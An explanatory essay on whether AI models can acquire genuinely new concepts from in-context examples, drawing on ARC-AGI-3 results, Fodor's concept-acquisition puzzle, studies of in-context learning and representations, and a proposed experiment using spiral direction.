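On the day ARC Prize published its results, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of large language models, called Astra impressive and probably a genuine advance. He had argued for years that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that an OpenAI system was now building them. Marcus wrote that nobody knew how robust the ability is. He expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and better results where a computer can check the answer. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works, and called his own judgement very tentative.

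Later results answer part of his question. By November, models from three companies had scored above 97% on unpublished games, so the ability doesn't depend on one unusual model or a lucky run. The organisers had made the unpublished games harder than the public ones and given them largely different mechanics. The models are therefore unlikely to have just memorised solutions, though training on many similar games could still have helped. In games of this kind, the best models can now learn unfamiliar rules from about as much experience as people need, or less.

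The games don't test whether the models could do the same with photographs. Every square has exactly one of 16 colours and a known location. The images have no shadow, perspective or blur, and no object's edge falls between two squares. A model that reads the numbers is in nearly the same position as the models that Ogata and colleagues gave the true attributes of each picture. It still has to group the squares into objects, but it can do that by calculation.

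Irregular shapes are harder to reduce to numbers than grids. A program can tell exactly which squares belong to a block, but someone has to see the slight curve of a fish's jaw before writing a rule about it. GPT-6 Astra was poor at counting things in HumanSightBench's pictures.

Gemini 4 Argon took both ARC-AGI-3 and the Gavagai test, which allows a more direct comparison. It scored 97.5% on the games with the adapter, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.762 when it had to tell a new species from others of the same genus. The two scales measure different things, and people might also find the species hard to tell apart. The model also could not ask for another photograph in the Gavagai test, whereas it could always make another move in a game.

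## Acquiring a concept versus recombining known ones

When GPT-6 Astra learns an unfamiliar game, the rules it writes down concern colours, positions and movements, all of which it could represent before it started. A sceptic can therefore accept its scores and still deny that it has formed a new concept. The argument goes like this:

1. Training fixes a model's weights, and the weights determine which features and relations the model can represent.
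2. An example in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only make the model select or combine features it already has.
3. A concept is new only if it depends on a feature or relation that the learner could not represent before.
4. Therefore, no example in a prompt can give a model a new concept.

If this is right, models form concepts only by recombining what they could already represent, and never acquire a new feature or relation.

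Much depends on what "can represent" means in the first step. A model's internal state for a picture depends on both its weights and the earlier part of the prompt, so training fixes how the model would respond to every possible prompt rather than one list of features it uses in all of them. If "can represent" covers everything the model would represent after some prompt, the first step is true but uninformative, because something similar holds for any learner. What a baby will learn from an experience, for example, also depends on the existing state of its brain. If the phrase covers only what the model represents without the example, the second step needs evidence, since the example might lead the model to compute something new.

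The argument is stronger for pictures than for text. In a model with a separate vision encoder, the examples usually do not affect how the encoder processes a new picture. An example therefore cannot recover a detail the encoder has discarded, although a model that can zoom in may still find it.

People in online debates about AI also make a looser version of the argument, that an example may prompt a model to use a concept from its training but can't teach it a new one. One reply is that learning ability comes in degrees, and that models are still worse at learning than the most capable people but keep improving, even on tasks people choose because models haven't already learned them. The ARC-AGI-3 scores from 2026 do show improvement. But a model with more training also has more concepts that an example could prompt it to use, so rising scores alone can't show that the argument is wrong.

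### The same argument about people

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made much the same argument about the human mind. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005) provides a transcript of a symposium at which he gave a short version. To learn a concept, Fodor said, a person has to form and confirm a hypothesis about it. Learning the concept of a bachelor means confirming that it is the concept of an unmarried man. But nobody can consider that hypothesis without thinking about unmarried men, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. Similarly, a learner who concludes that a dax is anything striped must already be able to think about stripes.

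Rule and Piantadosi explain in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) that Fodor called this process "belief fixation" to distinguish it from learning a concept. Xu and Tenenbaum's account of the word "fep" fits his description well, because Bayes' rule changes the probability the learner assigns to each meaning but never adds a new one. Rule and Piantadosi point out that the argument also covers neural networks, because training picks one setting of the weights from those the network's design allows. If Fodor is right, a model gains no new concepts from training either, so the sceptic has no reason to treat prompts differently from training.

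The argument doesn't separate models from people either. Fodor accepted that it applies to everyone, and held that people don't learn even a concept such as "carburetor". Anyone who thinks that people form new concepts and models don't must also show that people can gain features in a way that a model reading a prompt cannot. Fodor left room for this, because he thought people might acquire concepts without learning them, somewhat as a gosling becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees. A human brain also changes physically as it takes in an example, but the sceptic would need evidence that such changes can give people a new feature after one example. People's successes with Dalmatians, aliens and handwritten characters aren't enough, because familiar features could explain them all.

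### Where new features could come from

At the same symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler objected that babies can't start by testing hypotheses, because they have no concepts to state them in. Mandler proposed that babies instead redescribe what they see using about 16 innate elements, such as paths, containers and contact. Their first concept of an animal might be something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. This account doesn't involve hypothesis testing, but it still builds concepts from a fixed set of elements.

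Susan Carey, another psychologist, argues in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (2004) that learning can create more powerful ways of representing things than the learner had at the start. The usual example is number. A child first learns to recite "one, two, three, four" like a rhyme, then connects the first few words with groups of one, two and three things. Eventually the child notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing, and this gives "seven" a meaning. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick quote Carey's claim that such learning goes beyond building new concepts from earlier ones. In *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?* (2011), the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke gives reasons to doubt that children learn whole numbers this way.

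Even if Carey is right that children learn natural numbers by bootstrapping, and that this does more than recombine concepts they already have, the example offers little support for one-shot learning. Rule and Piantadosi note that children need many years to master natural numbers.

In 1998, the psychologists Philippe Schyns, Robert Goldstone and Jean-Pierre Thibaut argued that people also create new visual features when they need them to tell categories apart. In an experiment by Schyns and Luc Rodet, participants learned to sort pictures of invented "Martian cells". Cells in one category contained a particular blob, cells in another contained a different blob, and cells in a third contained both blobs side by side. People who learned the single blobs first tended to put a new cell in the third category even when its two blobs were apart. People who learned the third category first tended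 not to, apparently because they saw the joined blobs as a single shape. The features people learned depended on the order in which they learned the categories.

Whether a visual feature is new or a new combination of known ones depends on which features one treats as basic. Everyone in the experiment could already see edges and curves and merely grouped them differently, so a sceptic can argue that they acquired no new concept. But the same argument would rule out almost any new visual feature, because a neural network computes all its features from pixels, including those for stripes and cats. The sceptic hasn't specified which features are basic.

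### A new combination as a new concept

One can also reject the sceptic's third step and count a new combination of old parts as a new concept. Rule and Piantadosi give the example of fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which contestants jump onto a pole standing in a canal, climb it as it tips, and try to land as far away as possible on the other side. Someone who reads this description for the first time gains at least a rough concept of the sport, even though they already knew what jumping, poles and canals were.

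In 1981, Fodor suggested that a person could learn a combination of known concepts. The combination might at first be available only as a hypothesis to test, and become available for reasoning and memory once the learner had confirmed it. By 2008 he had decided that people can't learn even combinations. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) argue against this later position.

Fodor's earlier suggestion separates what a learner could express from what it can actually use. Under the definition of a concept that Ogata and colleagues use, a learner with 100 attributes can express

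2¹⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ concepts

Nobody could consider more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of known concepts, so finding the right one is an achievement. Rule and Piantadosi compare the mind to a programming language. No program written in Python lets Python express something it could not express before, but someone still has to write the program. They add that people have limited time and memory, so in practice a learned combination can make new thoughts possible.

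For most purposes this reply seems right. A user who wants a model to recognise a dax from one picture has no reason to care whether the model could have expressed the concept before seeing the picture. The sceptic's distinction matters only when no combination of the model's existing features can separate daxes from other things.

### Unfamiliar objects with familiar parts

Recombining known concepts may explain some human concept learning. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (Zhou, Feinman and Lake, 2024) opens with the example of a "breakfast machine", a kitchen appliance that combines a coffee maker, a toaster oven and a griddle. Someone who knows the three separate appliances can understand the combined one from a single picture.

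The experiments used "alien figures" made of up to three simple shapes joined along their sides. The researchers designed the shapes to look unfamiliar, but showed participants all four possible shapes before each problem, so participants only had to learn how the shapes could combine. Participants saw between one and six figures with the same name, then decided which of 9 to 13 others shared it. Depending on the problem, the examples suggested that the name referred to one fixed arrangement, any figure containing a certain shape, or any shape attached to a copy of itself.

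People generally assumed that rotating a figure or attaching its parts differently did not change its category. Many accepted rotated figures even after seeing several examples that all faced the same way.

Zhou and colleagues compared these answers with those of a system that looks for short programs that could have generated the examples. One program might attach a shape to a copy of itself. As in Xu and Tenenbaum's account, the system ranks programs higher if they generate few figures beyond the examples. The researchers adjusted the system's settings to fit people's answers, then removed parts to see which ones mattered.

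| System | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.90 |
| Without rules that apply to any shape, such as "a shape and its copy" | 0.84 |
| Without rules about a shape that must be present | 0.81 |
| Overall similarity, from an image-recognition network | 0.58 |

Recombination can therefore account for most of these judgements if the learner has a rich enough set of ways to combine parts. A model that only recombines may be doing the same thing as the people in this experiment. But the researchers gave the system its parts and operations, so its success doesn't explain how a learner could acquire them.

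People did differ from the system when they had to make new figures. For example, if they saw three of the four possible orientations, they often chose the fourth, whereas the system had no preference for it. Excluding 42 participants who only copied examples, people completed such patterns 59% of the time when the examples allowed it. A version of the system with neural networks came closer to people's choices after training that included this habit. But the habit concerns how to choose a good example and doesn't require a new visual feature.

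### Recognising a task and learning one

Machine-learning researchers have tried to find out whether examples remind language models of something or teach them something. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the first ability task recognition and the second task learning. A model might see several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and recognise that it has to judge the reviewer's opinion, which it can already do. In that case, it doesn't matter which label goes with which review. For K examples, each consisting of a text xᵢ and a label yᵢ, the probability of an answer y is the same with or without the pairing:

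P(y | x_test, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x_test, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The researchers measured recognition by assigning the labels at random. On average across 16 sets of texts, the smallest GPT-3 model still scored about 10 percentage points above guessing after eight examples. Larger models and more examples brought little improvement. To measure learning, they kept the correct pairing but replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers. Small models did poorly, but scores rose with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well as with the ordinary labels.

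That result shows that a model can learn from examples which number goes with which kind of review, something it could not have known in advance. But the model already knew the difference between a good review and a bad one, so it learned only new names, as with the chair called a "blomwich". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be connecting the examples with concepts they learned in training, which would make task learning an advanced kind of recognition.

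Later studies support the distinction between the two abilities but do not settle that question. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the abilities compete during training, and that models learned less well from examples when the competition was stronger. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced the two abilities to different attention heads, components that carry information between parts of a prompt. When the researchers removed the recognition heads, models largely lost the ability to recognise the task. Removing the learning heads mainly made models choose the wrong label more often.

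The same study found that the recognition heads move the model's internal state into the region that represents a task's labels. The learning heads then turn it towards the correct label within that region. Arguably, even the "learning" heads therefore work inside a space that training had already created.

### Whether examples change what a model represents

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for changes inside the model Llama 3.1 8B. They placed common words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid, then took a random walk between neighbouring squares and put the words they passed into a prompt. The model had to continue the walk without seeing the grid.

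The researchers measured how well the model's internal state reflected the layout with

E = Σ A_ij ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers the model uses to represent word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. A low E means neighbouring words have similar lists. E fell as the prompt grew longer. Shortly after E reached its minimum, the model became much better at choosing a valid next word. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" had similar lists in the model's early layers, but in later layers their lists were on opposite sides, as the words were in the ring.

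So examples can change a model's representations as well as select among them. The model represented "apple" differently because of its position in the ring, which the model could not have learned from training text. But it also retained what it had learned in training. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled order, the normal order still dominated the model's internal state, and the new order appeared as a weaker pattern beside it. The experiment also does not show the model acquiring a new feature, since grids, rings and all the words were already familiar, and the model needed long prompts rather than a single example.

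Researchers can also detect representations that a model doesn't use to answer. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call these inert in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They tested open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, which reliably continued a walk when they could do so immediately. The models did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a separate reply, although their internal states reflected the layout equally well.

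In a harder test, the prompt contained a walk followed by pairs of words in which the second word was, for example, two squares below the first. The models had to complete a new pair. On a grid of 16 words, the open models got about 40% right. Some of them scored above 75% when the prompt gave the position of every word, so their main difficulty was using a layout they had to infer. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 had some success with words in a line but did very badly with grids.

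Lepori and colleagues tested these models from 2025, but not the models that later mastered ARC-AGI-3. Their distinction is close to Fodor's 1981 suggestion that a combination becomes a person's concept only when it is available for general thought. A model that can continue a pattern but can't use it for anything else has less than a full concept.

### How new the tested concepts were

None of these experiments gave a model a visual feature it lacked. The tests of vision-language models can be graded the same way, by what the model probably didn't have before the example.

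| Test | What the model has to learn | What is probably new |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects with invented names | that a chair is a "blomwich" | a name |
| Artificial Gavagai pictures | which of three attributes defines the concept | a name for a known attribute |
| Feathered lion, boar-toaster | where the name stops applying | a combination |
| "Fully novel" objects | where the name stops applying | a combination |
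| ARC-AGI-3 games | what the keys and objects do | a combination |
| New species with close relatives | which small difference matters | a combination, perhaps a feature |
| Bongard problem 19 | that the direction of the "neck" matters | perhaps a feature |

The artificial Gavagai pictures are a weaker test of acquiring new concepts than they might seem. A woolly horse with tiger stripes is a new combination, but the right answer is always a single familiar attribute, such as "tiger-striped". The model has to work out which attribute the label refers to, but it doesn't have to learn a new concept.

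Tür and colleagues describe their "fully novel" objects as designed from scratch, but they had an image generator draw them from five written lists of features. One entry reads "exactly six curly protrusions that twist in alternating directions". Five lists of only ten entries each would allow 100,000 different objects, so it is easy to produce one that nobody has seen. But the generator could draw them all from written descriptions, which suggests that such systems could already represent the features. The researchers also found that the generator had less trouble creating and altering these objects than familiar ones. It may have added details that weren't in the descriptions, but nobody has shown that a model lacked the features to represent them.

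The "neck" comes closest to a new feature. Langenfeld and colleagues argue that Bongard problems are meant to make solvers define new visual elements for each problem. But a solver could build the neck from the familiar concepts "narrow", "wide" and "between". GPT-4o used the word "neck" in its answer, so it had probably already learned the concept from bottles and vases.

Even in people, it is difficult to show that a feature was missing from a concept. Mandler had seen countless faces but was over 50 before noticing that people's eyes are level with their ears. This had always been visible, but it hadn't become part of Mandler's concept of a face.

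### Whether a concept has to last

A model keeps a concept it forms from a prompt only while it has the prompt, whereas many of the children who learned "chromium" still knew the word weeks later. One could argue that the model therefore hasn't acquired the concept.

Someone who learns a card game at a party and forgets it by morning still understood it while playing, so forgetting a concept doesn't show that it was never understood. Developers can also use software outside the model to save its notes or the original picture and add them to the next prompt. If the software saves the picture, the model has to work out the concept again each time. If it saves a written rule, the model can reuse that rule, but this only works for concepts that can be put into words. Textual inversion avoids this restriction by storing a list of numbers, but it needs separate training for each item.

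A better question is whether a learner can use the concept for something new. Bongard's sequence of problems depends on this, since the neck from problem 18 returns in problem 19. Programmers similarly name a piece of code and reuse it in later programs. Rule and Piantadosi mention research on "library learning" in which any such named piece counts as a basic element, however complicated it is inside.

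A model could use one new concept to learn another within a single conversation. After learning "dax" from one picture, it might learn from a second that a "wug" is a dax with a hole in it, and then sort new pictures by whether they show wugs. If it sorted them correctly, it would have used the dax as a building block, even if it forgot both words afterwards. Remembering them would make the concepts more useful, since the user wouldn't have to explain them again.

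### An experiment that could separate the two views

To find out whether an example can give a model a new feature, researchers need to know that the model lacked that feature beforehand. They can't control what a commercial model has learned, so they would have to train their own models.

The direction of a spiral would be a convenient feature to use because a clockwise spiral and its mirror image differ only in which way they turn. The researchers could train a first model on captioned pictures, showing each picture both normally and mirrored with the same caption. They would leave out captions with words such as "left" or "clockwise", and pictures containing writing. The training would then not reward the model for distinguishing a picture from its mirror image. A second model would train on the same pictures with captions that did mention direction.

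Both models should feed image patches almost raw into the language model. A separate encoder might lose the direction before the examples could have any effect, and a failure would then show only that the information was gone.

Next, the researchers would check that the first model lacked the feature. They could train a small classifier to predict which way a spiral turns from the model's internal state. The classifier might have some success even with an untrained network, which still passes on some information about where things are. But if it did no better with the first model than with an untrained network of the same design, training had probably not produced the feature. If it did better, the researchers would have to choose a different feature.

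Each model would then see a clockwise spiral labelled as a dax and its mirror image labelled as not a dax, followed by new spirals in other sizes and colours. The researchers would also teach the first model concepts based on features it did have, such as stripes. Without this control, a failure on the spirals might mean that the model couldn't learn from prompts at all. This is a real risk with very small or barely trained models, such as the early ones in which Ge and colleagues found almost no sensitivity to arrangement.

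If examples can only select and combine existing features, the first model should learn "striped" but stay near 0.5 in balanced accuracy on the spirals, while the second model should do well on both. If examples can produce a new feature, the first model's score on the spirals should rise, perhaps only after dozens of examples. The classifier should then also predict the direction of new spirals more accurately from the model's internal state. To test whether the model uses this representation, the researchers could erase it and see whether the answers get worse. They could also repeat the test with larger models, which should need fewer examples if learning ability comes in degrees.

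A sceptic could still call a success recombination, because the model must have worked out the direction from the positions of the patches. But the second model would have worked out the direction from the same positions during training, and the sceptic's first step counts what a model learns in training as a feature.
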